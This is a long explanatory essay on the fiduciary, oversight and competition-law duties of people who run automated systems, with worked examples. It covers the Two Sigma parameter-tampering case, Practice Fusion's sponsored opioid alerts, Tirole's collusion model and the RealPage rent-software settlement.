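Consent releases a fiduciary only if the principal understands what she is agreeing to. Under *Hopcraft*, the fiduciary must disclose all the material facts, and partial disclosure is no defence. Similarly, the SEC says that an adviser who already has a conflict cannot simply say that it "may" have one. A clause allowing a manager to "adjust the trading program from time to time" would therefore not cover adjustments that benefit the manager's own portfolio.

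### Why the rules are strict

The Lord Chancellor in *Keech* worried that few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries if trustees could take a lease themselves whenever the landlord refused to renew it for the beneficiary. A child beneficiary cannot tell how hard the trustee argued with the landlord. Economists would call this a hidden-action problem, and the law deals with it by taking away the trustee's profit whether or not he did his best.

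Suppose the trustees of a pension fund appoint a manager to run their trading program. She may pause an order if the market data look wrong. At ten o'clock the program is due to buy a million shares in a company at about £20. She sees nothing wrong with the data, but she pauses the order for twenty minutes and buys 20,000 of the shares for herself at £20. Then she releases the fund's order, which pushes the price up to £20.50, and sells her shares for a profit of £10,000. Her order is too small to move the price and the market is otherwise quiet, so the fund pays an average of £20.25, as it would have at ten.

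The fund has lost nothing, so a claim for compensation would give it nothing, but a claim based on loyalty would give it the £10,000, perhaps less her dealing costs. This remedy is called an account of profits in England and disgorgement in the United States. The fund must show that she owed it loyalty and that her profit came from her position. If she says the trustees agreed, she must prove they knew the material facts.

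She might argue that she had planned to buy the shares anyway. The UK Supreme Court considered a similar defence from three men who diverted a business opportunity from the companies they served. According to Blackstone Chambers' *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), they made a profit of about $170 million and had to hand over all of it except a 25% allowance for their work. They wanted the court to ask whether they could have made the same money without breaching their duties. The leading judgment in the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025) rejected this test because it would weaken the deterrent. It also treated the profit as the principal's property from the moment the fiduciary makes it, so the fiduciary must hand it over whether or not the principal suffered a loss.

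The judges agreed on the result but not the theory. Lord Leggatt thought the claimant must show that the breach caused the profit, and that the companies had done so. The legal scholar David Wilde questions at least part of the court's approach in *Causation and the fiduciary ‘No Profit’ rule*. The disagreement would rarely help someone like the pension manager, who made her money by moving the fund's order. It matters more for an operator who learns something useful at work and makes a profit years later.

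The SEC, too, can obtain disgorgement without proving that investors lost money, as the US Supreme Court held unanimously in *Sripetch v. SEC* on 4 June 2026 (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*). The defendant had run fraudulent schemes in cheap shares, and the SEC sought over $4.1 million from him (Katten, *The Supreme Court Rejects Further Limits on SEC Disgorgement*). An earlier decision, *Liu v. SEC* (2020), generally limits disgorgement to net profits, and Justice Thomas raised the question of whether defendants now have a right to a jury (Lowenstein Sandler, *Supreme Court Confirms SEC Can Obtain Disgorgement Without Proving Investor Loss*).

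The law helps the principal further if somebody bribes the fiduciary. Suppose a broker had paid the pension manager £5,000 to delay the order. As the UK Supreme Court recounts in *Hopcraft*, English courts presume that a bribe influenced the person who took it and allow no evidence to the contrary. The fund would therefore not have to prove what was in the manager's mind when she pressed "pause". It could also recover the amount of the bribe from the broker without proving any loss.

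These rules make it easier to win a case, but not to discover grounds for one. Disgorgement takes back only the £10,000, so on its own it would deter the pension manager only if she were certain to be caught.

### May a fiduciary rely on the system?

The law on delegating work to other people shows roughly what fiduciaries would have to do if they relied on software instead. In England, the Trustee Act 2000 lets the trustees of an ordinary private trust appoint someone to manage investments. They must choose that person carefully, provide a written policy, keep the arrangement under review and consider whether to step in. If they do all this, they are generally not liable for the manager's mistakes.

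Software cannot be an agent of this kind, because it has no legal personality and nobody can sue it. A trustee who invests through a program is probably using a tool to make the investment herself, so she cannot blame the program as she might blame a manager. The Act's steps are still a sensible guide to what a careful trustee would do. They resemble the advance rules and later inspections that Baum and colleagues propose for AI agents.

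Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a statute gives directors a defence if they rely in good faith on company records, reports from officers and employees, or experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. A report from an officer who has tested a model would fit this defence more easily than the model's raw output.

The defence also requires that the information be worth relying on. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union agreed to sell the company at $55 a share after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive. They did not ask how he had arrived at the price. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent. A board that approved a sale because a program valued the company at $55 a share, without asking about the program's assumptions, would be open to much the same finding.

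English law also requires directors to understand what they delegate. Barings bank collapsed in 1995 after a trader, Nick Leeson, lost £827 million, partly because he controlled the records of his own trades. When the government sought to ban former Barings directors from running companies, the High Court held that directors may delegate tasks but must know enough about the business to supervise those who carry them out. A director whose company uses a trading algorithm should know what it trades, how much it can lose and who would notice if it went wrong, even if she could not write it herself.

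These rules require a fiduciary to keep enough power to find out how the system is performing, change its instructions and stop using it, but she need not approve every trade. If trustees signed a contract that barred them for two years from suspending a trading program, a court might find that they had given away a discretion they were supposed to keep. Companies have more freedom to commit themselves by contract. But each director of an English company must exercise independent judgement, so a director who always votes as a program recommends risks breaching that duty even if the recommendations are good.

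Fagan expects loyalty and care to matter less as automation removes managers' discretion. He suggests that, at the extreme, a manager would be more like a trustee who protects property than a director who makes business decisions. This may be right for a program that sends out newsletters. But with an investment program, someone still chooses what it should maximise, which products it may buy and when to switch it off. These are large decisions, and the person who makes them may have a personal interest in the outcome.

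### The duty to monitor

A director who has approved a system must also monitor it to some extent afterwards. The leading American case is *Caremark* (1996), which concerned a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after investigations into payments to doctors who referred patients. Shareholders claimed the directors should have prevented this. The Delaware Court of Chancery approved a small settlement and said that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them.

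In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors breach their duty of oversight if they completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore what it shows. AmSouth, the bank in that case, had paid $50 million because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The claim against its directors failed because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though it had not worked.

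The court treated this as a duty of loyalty rather than care. This matters because Delaware companies can exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Classifying the duty this way also makes claims hard to win, because shareholders have to show that directors knew they were failing in their duty.

*Boeing* (2021) is the decision closest to automated systems. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss it, and treated the first crash mainly as a publicity problem. The court allowed the claim against the directors to proceed, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. The insurers paid this money to Boeing, not to the families of the dead, because the directors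 owed their duty to the company.

Courts have been less willing to find a breach when the risk is commercial and the company has broken no law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach its customers. The directors may have paid too little attention to security, but the shareholders had not shown that they acted in bad faith. A bank's directors who never ask how often their fraud software freezes honest customers' accounts may be poor directors without breaching their duties under *Caremark*. They would be more likely to be held liable if a regulator had told them that the freezes were illegal and they had done nothing.

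Officers, the senior executives who run a company day to day, have a similar duty. In *McDonald's* (2023), the court held that the company's former head of human resources had to watch for problems within his own area and report serious ones upwards. Shareholders had alleged that he ignored widespread sexual harassment and took part in it. The court later dismissed the claims against him because the shareholders had not shown that they could sue without first asking the board to do so. In *Segway v. Cai*, decided the same year, the court confirmed that officers are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith.

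The head of the bank's fraud department could owe this duty if she counts as an officer, but the employee who reviews accounts would not. Investment advisers have less protection, because the SEC does not always need to prove bad faith. In 2025 it penalised Two Sigma, an investment firm, for leaving known weaknesses in its trading models open to misuse.

### Scale, contracts and divided loyalty

ZwillGen describes a "supervision paradox" in which one human adviser nominally supervises 10,000 software-managed accounts. If she worked 1,900 hours a year and did nothing else, she could give each account about eleven minutes a year. ZwillGen argues that she exercises no real judgement over any particular decision, and that the fiduciary duty weakens as human involvement declines.

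This is a strong objection to relying on the adviser alone. But the firm also promised to serve these clients, and its duty does not shrink because it hired too few people. It can be held responsible for choosing to take on the ten-thousandth account. Scale can even make some disloyalty easier to find. If the firm instructs its software to prefer funds that pay the firm a commission, that one instruction affects all 10,000 clients, and an investigator may be able to find it in the settings. The same bias would be much harder to detect if a hundred human advisers each leaned slightly towards those funds.

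The objection is stronger when applied to the duty of care. Nobody has time to notice that one client has lost her job and should take less risk, unless the system prompts her for this information or refers her case to a person. ZwillGen also doubts that product liability, which concerns defects and safety, would fill the gap, since a program can work as its maker intended and still serve the wrong person's interests. One of its suggestions is to place fiduciary-like duties on developers.

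Another worry is that firms will remove the duties by contract, which the law allows to a surprising extent. Under English law, a fiduciary duty must fit the terms of the parties' contract, so an estate agent may act for several competing sellers without breaching his duty to any of them. Delaware lets the members of a limited liability company eliminate fiduciary duties, although they must still observe an implied promise of good faith and fair dealing.

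Other fiduciary relationships have a minimum duty that no contract can remove. An English trust deed can excuse a trustee's negligence, even gross negligence, but not dishonesty. ERISA generally voids such exemptions for pension plans, and the SEC does not allow investment advisers to contract out of their federal fiduciary duty as a whole. An adviser can still obtain a client's consent to a specific conflict of interest, but automation makes this harder to do properly, because an adviser that doesn't know why its software ranks certain funds higher cannot explain to the client what she is accepting.

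The remaining objection is that an operator cannot be loyal to both her employer and the public. *Hopcraft* gives only a partial answer. A trustee can fairly divide a fund between beneficiaries who want different things because he has no interest of his own in the result. The fraud reviewer's situation is different because her employer, the bank, wants to avoid fraud losses, while the customer wants to use his money.

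*Mothew* is a closer case because the solicitor acted for both borrower and lender. A fiduciary may serve two principals whose interests could conflict if both give informed consent. But if she can no longer do her duty to one without failing the other, she must stop acting for at least one of them. A reviewer who faces this conflict forty times a day cannot follow that rule by resigning each time.

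Some professions avoid the problem by ranking their duties. An English barrister works for her client, but her duty to the court comes first, so the client cannot instruct her to mislead a judge. A legislature could rank operators' duties in the same way. The fraud reviewer would still serve the bank, but she would owe an overriding duty not to falsify her reasons or hide known errors, and the bank could not punish her for complying. The customer would gain an honest record of why she froze his account, even though she had never promised to put his interests first.

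## How do conflicts of interest arise, and what stops an operator acting on them?

An operator has a conflict of interest when a private interest or a rival duty could sway how she uses her discretion. A pension fund manager who can pause a trading program has a conflict as soon as she owns shares that the program trades, even if she never misuses that power. If she pauses the program for her own benefit, fiduciary law takes away her profit, but only if someone finds out, and many operators with conflicts are not fiduciaries. Employers and regulators therefore also try to remove the temptation or make it harder to act on.

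### Where the conflict comes from

Pay is an obvious source of conflicts of interest. Suppose the bank gave its fraud reviewer a bonus for every fraud she stopped, and counted each freeze as a fraud until the customer proved otherwise. She would earn more by freezing honest customers' accounts, without having to lie to anyone.

An operator's personal investments can create a conflict too. The SEC (2025) alleges that two employees of a company that helps others submit official filings used clients' confidential information to trade in those clients' shares, in a $2 million scheme. As alleged, the scheme required only access to information passing through the system, not the power to override it.

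Someone outside the organisation may also pay the operator, or the company that supplies her software, to favour a product. For example, a broker might bribe a fund manager to delay an order. A vendor can influence the manager less obviously by offering her employer a discount that grows with the number of trades.

Finally, an employer's interests may conflict with its clients'. Virtu Americas is a broker that handles customers' trades and also trades with its own money, so its traders could profit from knowing what customers were doing. The SEC alleged that in 2018 and early 2019 those traders could access customers' trading data through "widely known and frequently shared generic usernames and passwords", according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for Q4 2025*. The complaint concerned the risk of misuse, and Virtu accepted a court judgment without admitting or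 denying the allegations. Shared passwords also make misuse harder to investigate, because a log shows which account opened the data but not who was using it.

An employer usually wants to stop staff who rig their bonuses or take bribes, because it bears the losses. It has much less reason to stop staff who favour it over its clients. Internal controls may be enough when staff cheat their employer, but clients need external protection when the employer benefits.

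### The Two Sigma case

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, uses models to forecast the prices of shares and other assets, and trades for its clients based on those forecasts. The SEC's January 2025 order against the firm describes how one of its researchers was able to change models already in use. The firm settled the case without admitting the findings.

Researchers could not change the code of the firm's approved models because the firm had locked it. But some models took their parameters from a separate database that numerous employees could edit. Parameters are settings that control how a model behaves, such as the weight it gives to last week's prices. Changing enough of them can turn an approved model into a different one, even if its code stays the same.

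Employees had raised this weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not deal with it until August 2023. From November 2021, a researcher altered 14 live models that he had created or helped to create. In June 2022, the firm introduced a ticket process for researchers to request parameter changes, but nobody reviewed the requests before the firm applied them.

The researcher had an incentive to make the changes because of how the firm valued models. A new model had to produce predictions that added to the existing ones instead of duplicating them (Stempel, 2025, *US charges Two Sigma quant researcher with $165m fraud*). The authorities say the researcher's models in effect copied others while appearing to be original.

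A copied model can distort a firm's trading even if the original is good. Suppose a firm averages two forecasts for a share, a rise of 2% and a fall of 1%, and so expects a rise of 0.5%. If the designer of a third model secretly copies the 2% forecast, the average becomes 1%. The firm now expects twice the rise without any new information, and may buy more shares than it intended. The copy also looks as accurate as the original, so its designer can earn a bonus for somebody else's work.

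At Two Sigma, the altered models led some funds to gain more than $400 million and others to lose about $165 million. The funds were separate clients, and an adviser cannot excuse a loss to one client by pointing to another's gain. A manager who looked only at total profits might have thought the researcher was doing well, because the funds together came out at least $235 million ahead. Two Sigma repaid the losses and paid $90 million in penalties.

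According to Stempel, the scheme came to light in 2023, when employees noticed that the researcher's models agreed with other models more often than they should have, and the firm began to investigate. The evidence came from the models' output, although the firm could have looked for it in the database years earlier.

### The cases against Jian Wu

In September 2025, the authorities brought two cases against the researcher, Jian Wu. In the civil case, the SEC accuses him of telling Two Sigma that his models made unique forecasts while secretly changing them to replicate others (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). The SEC is seeking his gains with interest, a penalty, and an order barring him from working for an investment adviser.

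Federal prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. They allege that he tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform and that, after the firm found him out, he altered the models again to hide his earlier changes. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the announcement of the charges by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, described him as a fugitive. Neither case appears to have reached a judgment by October 2026, so the claims remain allegations.

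In December 2023, Wu asked a court to make the firm name employees who had discussed him with investors and journalists. At the time, he claimed that any losses resulted from "abysmally weak controls and reckless investments decisions" (Mint, *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says*). He also said that researchers commonly changed their models without approval.

The SEC's findings support part of his complaint, because they describe a firm that let numerous employees change live models and ignored warnings about it. If unapproved changes were routine, prosecutors may find it harder to prove that Wu knew his were forbidden. But that would not explain or excuse testing the models on misleading data or covering up the changes, if he did either.

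### What failed at the firm

The firm protected the code but neglected the parameters, although both determined what the models did. It could have let researchers propose parameter changes but allowed only a separate team to make them. A nightly automated check of the live parameters against the approved ones would probably have caught unauthorised changes within a day.

The ticket process could have corrected this, but a researcher only had to fill in a form to get a change. For the process to act as a check, the firm would have needed a reviewer who could see how the change affected the model's forecasts and reject it.

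The firm's pay arrangements gave researchers a strong reason to exploit these gaps. Wu said he received $4.2 million for 2020, $2.8 million for 2021 and about $23 million for 2022. It is risky to base a bonus on a measure that the researcher can manipulate, even though a firm can reasonably pay large bonuses for good models. If prosecutors are right about the test data, Wu influenced both the models and the evidence that his employer used to judge them. An employer can reduce this risk by having someone else test each model on data that its designer has never seen.

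The SEC also objected to the firm's agreements with departing employees, which required them to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. Anyone who had already complained would have to refuse to sign or make a false statement. Employees had known about the database since 2019, and the firm had not acted on their warnings, so a report to the regulator might have been the quickest way to get it fixed.

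A feud between Two Sigma's founders may have made matters worse. One founder ran the researchers who designed the models, and the other ran the engineers who built the trading systems that used them. Hindustan Times' *A Hedge-Fund Billionaire's Two Bitter Wars* reports that the two teams argued during the pandemic over how to divide the bonus pool. By 2023 the firm was telling regulators that its founders' disagreements were a material risk. Controlling who could change a model's parameters may well have required both teams to cooperate. Wu blamed the feud for the weak controls, though he had an obvious interest in doing so. One founder is now accusing the other in arbitration of breaching his fiduciary duty and hiding conflicts of interest.

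### A conflict the operator cannot see

Wu allegedly knew exactly what he stood to gain. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that kept electronic health records, had a conflict of interest that the doctors using its software did not know about.

The electronic health record company Practice Fusion supported itself through drug advertising instead of software sales, according to the law firm Dorsey (2020). Its software displayed clinical decision support alerts, which prompt a doctor to consider a treatment. Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) says the company asked for and received nearly $1 million from an opioid maker to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe its extended-release opioids.

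Drug companies helped decide when an alert would appear (Becker's Hospital Review's *Practice Fusion to pay $145M settlement, resolves kickback allegations*), and in some cases they drafted its wording (DocWire News' *Electronic Health Records Company Practice Fusion Inc. to Pay $145 Million*). The opioid alert conflicted with guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

In January 2020, Practice Fusion, a vendor of health records software, agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company admitted to a kickback scheme, in which it took payments for steering business to someone. Covington notes that this was the department's first criminal action against such a vendor.

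All the doctors who saw the alert remained free to ignore it. They received nothing from the drug maker, so an investigator examining their finances would have found no conflict. They could not warn their patients about the payment because they did not know about it, and they had no particular reason to distrust a prompt that looked like medical advice. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment trusted wrong suggestions in much the same way.

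Doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing alerts that drug companies had helped to design. Some of them would have prescribed the same drugs anyway, so the number of prescriptions does not show how many the alerts caused. Because the law against kickbacks prohibits the corrupt payment itself, the government did not have to prove that a particular patient would otherwise have received a safer drug.

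The company took $1 million and later settled for $145 million, but the settlement also covered other sponsored alerts and claims that the software lacked capabilities the company had certified, so only part of that sum was a penalty for this payment. If the company had expected to pay the full $145 million for taking the $1 million, even a 1% chance of detection would have made the deal a bad one. But nobody had prosecuted a company like this before, and its managers may have thought the chance was close to zero.

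A rule that binds only the person who makes the final decision won't cover this kind of conflict. The company that chooses the prompts needs its own duty not to sell influence over them. The same problem would arise at the bank if its software vendor earned a fee for every account frozen. The vendor would gain by lowering the score at which the software proposes a freeze, and the employee reviewing the accounts would see only that more customers had been flagged as suspicious.

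### A rule the SEC proposed and withdrew

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule to address a similar problem in finance. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the rule was meant to stop brokers and investment advisers from using predictive data analytics, including AI, to influence investors in ways that benefited the firm at the investors' expense. It could have covered a trading app that learned which notifications made customers trade more often, if frequent trading made money for the firm and lost money for its customers.

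Firms would have had to evaluate whether their software created conflicts of interest. If the software put the firm's interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, and telling investors about it would not have been enough.

The case for this approach was that one piece of software can influence a great many people before anyone complains. Investors may also struggle to understand a warning about a conflict that changes as the software learns. A firm may not know that its software has learned to promote expensive funds unless it tests for this, whereas a human adviser who prefers a fund because of its commission can recognise her own motive.

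Opponents thought the rule went much too far. The Insured Retirement Institute, which represents sellers of retirement products, complained that its broad, prescriptive burdens could discourage innovation and make it harder to serve clients (401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*). Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner who voted against the proposal, objected that it abandoned the SEC's usual reliance on disclosure. Critics also warned that its definition of the technology was broad enough to cover an ordinary spreadsheet.

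The definition was so broad that it created a serious problem, because firms would have had to spend time examining harmless tools. But the SEC could have narrowed the definition and still required firms to test software that is likely to influence what investors do. The objection about disclosure is weaker, because a firm that has not examined its software cannot tell investors what they are consenting to.

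On 12 June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew this proposal and 13 others, stating in *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) that it did not intend to issue a final rule. If it later decides to pursue one, it will have to publish a new proposal and invite comments again (Swan and Appelman, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*, 2025).

Advisers still owe their clients a fiduciary duty, and fraud remains illegal however a firm commits it. But clients can no longer expect a specific duty on firms to look for conflicts in software before it causes harm. Once harm has occurred, an investigator may have to work out why a program made a recommendation months earlier, even though the firm may have changed the program several times since.

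The SEC has also become less interested in weak controls where it does not allege fraud. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Mid-Year Update* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the SEC dropped a case against an adviser accused of having inadequate policies to prevent the misuse of confidential information, agreeing to a dismissal that bars it from bringing the same case again. In 2026 the agency was still stressing "quality over quantity", according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The judgment against Virtu shows that the SEC has not given up such cases altogether, but a firm that discovers an open database today has less reason to expect a $90 million penalty for leaving it open than it had in January 2025.

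### Comparing the remedies

The two main cases need different remedies because one involves an employee accused of deceiving his employer and the other involves a company that took money to influence its users.

| Remedy | Researcher rigs a model to raise his bonus | Drug maker pays for an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Little use, since he hides what he has done | Would warn doctors, if they noticed it |
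| Prohibition | Can ban secret changes, but hardly the bonus | Can ban the payment |
| Disqualification | Keeps him out of similar jobs | Can exclude the company from public health programmes |
| Separation of duties | Another team controls live parameters | Clinicians with no role in sales write the alerts |
| Deferred pay | Lets the employer cancel some of his bonus | Only helps if managers' pay is deferred too |

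Disclosure costs little and leaves the choice to the person affected, so it works best when that person understands the conflict and can go elsewhere. A pension fund's trustees could refuse to hire a manager who trades for herself, but a benefits claimant cannot choose another agency. There is also some evidence that disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when the experimenters disclosed this conflict, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. This was a game with small sums and no professional reputations at stake, so disclosure may work better among professionals who expect to deal with each other again.

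Banning private interests that conflict with an operator's job is relatively easy to enforce. If an employer bans its operators from owning anything that their trading program buys, an investigator can check their accounts without having to judge their motives. But the ban also restricts honest operators and rules out some harmless investments, so it makes most sense where operators can easily do without the private interest. Operators need to be paid, so an employer has to deal with conflicts of interest created by pay in some other way.

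Disqualification takes the decision away from the person with the conflict. If the fraud reviewer recognises her brother's name, the bank can give his account to a colleague. Reassignment is impractical if every account affects her bonus. A court or regulator can also disqualify someone from a whole industry after serious misconduct, as the SEC is trying to do with Wu. Such a ban usually comes only after clients have been harmed.

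Deferring part of a bonus gives the employer time to discover misconduct before paying all of it. Two Sigma cancelled $8 million in performance grants that it had awarded Wu for 2021 and 2022, but had not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses when the SEC sued him. The cancelled grants made up about 31% of the combined awards.

Deferral weakens the temptation, though it may not remove it. Suppose a researcher can add £1 million to her bonus by rigging a model, and her employer has a 60% chance of discovering this within three years. If she receives everything in cash, and her employer cannot get it back, she gains the full £1 million. If the employer defers half for three years, she can expect £500,000 at once and a 40% chance of the rest, or £700,000 on average. If it defers the whole amount, she can still expect £400,000. To remove the gain, she must also stand to lose pay that she earned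 honestly. With £*H* of honest pay at stake, rigging the model stops being profitable when

0.6 × *H* ≥ 0.4 × £1,000,000

so *H* must be at least about £667,000. Honest researchers would bear part of the cost of this arrangement, because they would wait years for their money and might lose it if the employer wrongly accused them.

Separation of duties would have addressed the weakness at Two Sigma most directly. A researcher could design a model and propose new parameters, while a second person tested them and a third put them into use. This slows down urgent changes, so the firm would need an emergency procedure with a prompt review afterwards. It must also pay reviewers differently from the researcher, because sharing a bonus pool that grows with the researcher's apparent success gives them a reason to approve changes without much scrutiny. Separation of duties still fails if a reviewer,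 however well paid and well informed, colludes with the researcher for a promised share of the proceeds.

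## How can operators collude, and how does the law deter it?

Collusion is secret cooperation, at a third party's expense, between people who are meant to check one another or compete. A model reviewer might collude with a researcher she oversees by approving his rigged settings for a share of his bonus. An operator can also collude with a vendor, as when the head of a bank's fraud department takes money from a software company to hide how often its product freezes honest customers' accounts. Operators at rival firms can collude too. The rent managers of two neighbouring apartment blocks might feed their private figures into one program and let it set the rents for both.

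As with conflicts of interest, an employer has little reason to stop misconduct that benefits it. A landlord makes more money if its rent manager coordinates rents with the manager of the building next door, so its tenants have to rely on competition law for protection.

### Paying a supervisor to disclose

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) set out the standard model of collusion inside an organisation. The model adds a supervisor to the usual principal and agent. The agent knows whether his task is easy or hard. If the principal wrongly believes that an easy task is hard, the agent can do less work for the same pay. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of how hard the task is, which she can hide but cannot forge.

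Suppose an investment firm pays a researcher a $1 million bonus if his forecasting model is original. A reviewer tests the model, and the results sometimes prove that it copies another one. If she reports this, he loses the bonus, so he would pay her up to $1 million to keep quiet. A secret payment is worth less to her than an open one, because she has to disguise it and cannot spend it freely. Tirole's later work with Jean-Jacques Laffont allows for this loss. If 60% of the value survives, the largest possible bribe is worth $600,000 to her, and the firm must offer her at least that much to disclose the results:

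reward ≥ share of the bribe's value that survives × value to the agent of hiding the evidence

The firm pays the reward only when the reviewer finds a copy. If that happens with 5% of models, the reward costs $30,000 per model on average. A reviewer who did not mind risk would accept a salary lower by the same amount, so keeping her honest would add nothing to the firm's average costs. Few employees would want so much of their pay to depend on how many copies they happened to find.

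The firm could instead reduce the stakes. Halving the researcher's bonus would halve the reward, to $300,000. Tirole found that a principal who fears collusion should weaken the agent's incentives for this reason. This is an argument against very large bonuses, even where the firm can measure performance well.

The reviewer has no reason to hide results that help the researcher. If she can prove his model is original, both want the firm to know. The firm should therefore be suspicious when tests that usually settle the question keep coming back "inconclusive" for one researcher.

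### How the law changes the sum

Courts will not enforce a contract to hide evidence. If the researcher promises to pay once his bonus arrives, the reviewer cannot sue him for breaking his word, and if he pays in advance, he cannot sue her for reporting him anyway. (A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically when its conditions are met, could remove some of this uncertainty.)

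Penalties make the deal less attractive to both sides. Britain's Bribery Act 2010, which covers private business as well as public officials, allows up to ten years in prison. Suppose the deal has a 10% chance of being discovered, and each side would then pay a $1 million fine. The researcher will offer no more than $900,000, which is worth $540,000 to the reviewer. Her own fine costs her another $100,000 on average.

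| What the law does | Most the bribe is worth to the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $600,000 |
| Refuses to enforce the promise, so he pays only two times in three | $400,000 |
| Fines each of them $1 million, with a 10% chance of discovery | $440,000 |
| Both | $260,000 |

The firm's reward has to match the figure in the right-hand column, so the law saves the firm up to $340,000 each time. The fines deter collusion only if the two colluders have enough money to pay them.

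The law can also encourage conspirators to report one another. Under the US Justice Department's leniency policy, which took its modern form in 1993, the first company to report a cartel before an investigation begins escapes prosecution, as do its employees who cooperate. If that company also cooperates with the victims, a 2004 statute lets it pay them only for the damage it caused, instead of three times the damage done by the whole cartel.

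Suppose two landlords secretly fix rents. Each expects to gain another $1.4 million by carrying on, and faces a 10% chance that the authorities will discover the cartel unaided and fine it $4 million. Without leniency, confessing would cost $4 million, so both keep quiet. With leniency, the first to confess pays nothing. Carrying on is still worth $1 million on average if the other landlord stays silent, but it costs $4 million if the other confesses. Write *q* for the chance that the other confesses. It is better to confess first when

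q × $4 million > (1 − q) × $1 million

which is true whenever *q* is above 20%. Each landlord therefore has to worry about the other's nerve as well as the authorities' skill.

Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) found that American cartel discoveries rose soon after the 1993 policy and then fell below their earlier level. One would expect this pattern if the policy first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones, although nobody can count the cartels that remain secret. Since 2025, the Justice Department has also offered some informants between 15% and 30% of the criminal fines that result from their reports.

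Offering leniency to those who confess has little effect on people who do not realise they are colluding, such as a rent manager who thinks she has just bought good software.

### When evidence can be forged

If the reviewer can forge test results, a $600,000 reward gives her a reason to frame an honest researcher. She could also threaten to do so unless he pays her. The firm could withhold the reward until someone else has repeated the test, but if a repeat exposes only half of all forgeries, a forger would still collect $300,000 on average. To remove this incentive, exposure must cost her at least $600,000.

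In *Bribery versus Extortion* (2010), Fahad Khalil, Jacques Lawarrée and Sungho Yun found that a principal may do best to keep rewards low and tolerate some bribery, but should never tolerate extortion. A researcher who copies a model and has to bribe the reviewer at least pays something for his misconduct, whereas a reviewer who extorts money from him after honest work gives him less reason to be honest.

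An employer can come closer to Tirole's assumption by having the system run the tests automatically and store the results where the reviewer cannot edit them. The reviewer might still ignore a bad result, but would find it harder to invent one.

### The RealPage case

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the allegations and the terms of the federal government's settlement with RealPage.

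Two of the company's products, AIRM and YieldStar, drew on confidential records from the systems landlords use to run their buildings. The records covered rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The products used each landlord's data to help produce recommendations for its competitors.

Such data can keep rents up even if nobody discusses prices. Suppose a landlord has ten empty apartments and does not know how many the building across the road has. She may cut her rents for fear that her competitor will do so first. If her software uses data showing that the other building is nearly full, it can recommend waiting. She can still cut her rents, but without that uncertainty she has less reason to compete.

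The government also objected to how the software handled recommendations. An auto-accept feature could put recommended rents into effect without anyone approving them individually. The software also used competitors' data to set a price floor and ceiling, and its recommendations could rise above the ceiling but not fall below the floor. Suppose the floor is $1,800 and the ceiling is $2,200. If the model calculates a rent of $1,700 in a weak week and $2,300 in a strong one, the software recommends $1,800 and then $2,300. These recommendations average $2,050, while the model's own figures average $2,000.

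Landlords who used RealPage's products also met at events the company organised, where, according to the complaint, they discussed pricing strategies and trends based on confidential data. Such discussions are closer to traditional collusion and would have been open to challenge even without the software.

A federal judge had approved the settlement by 19 May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The judgment does not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing, and no court has tried the government's allegations against it.

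### What RealPage and the landlords must now do

Under the judgment, RealPage's software may generally use only public information and the property owner's own confidential data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on other landlords' data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force. It may not train its existing models on geographic detail finer than a state.

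Other terms protect the landlord's discretion. RealPage may not prevent a landlord from rejecting a recommendation or impede the rejection, and it may not require or reward acceptance. It can still offer auto-accept, but each landlord must choose its own settings. The software must be able to recommend rents below the floor by the same percentage as it can above the ceiling, and the landlord chooses that percentage. If the landlord in the example chose 5%, the software could recommend $1,710 in the weak week, and the average would fall to $2,005.

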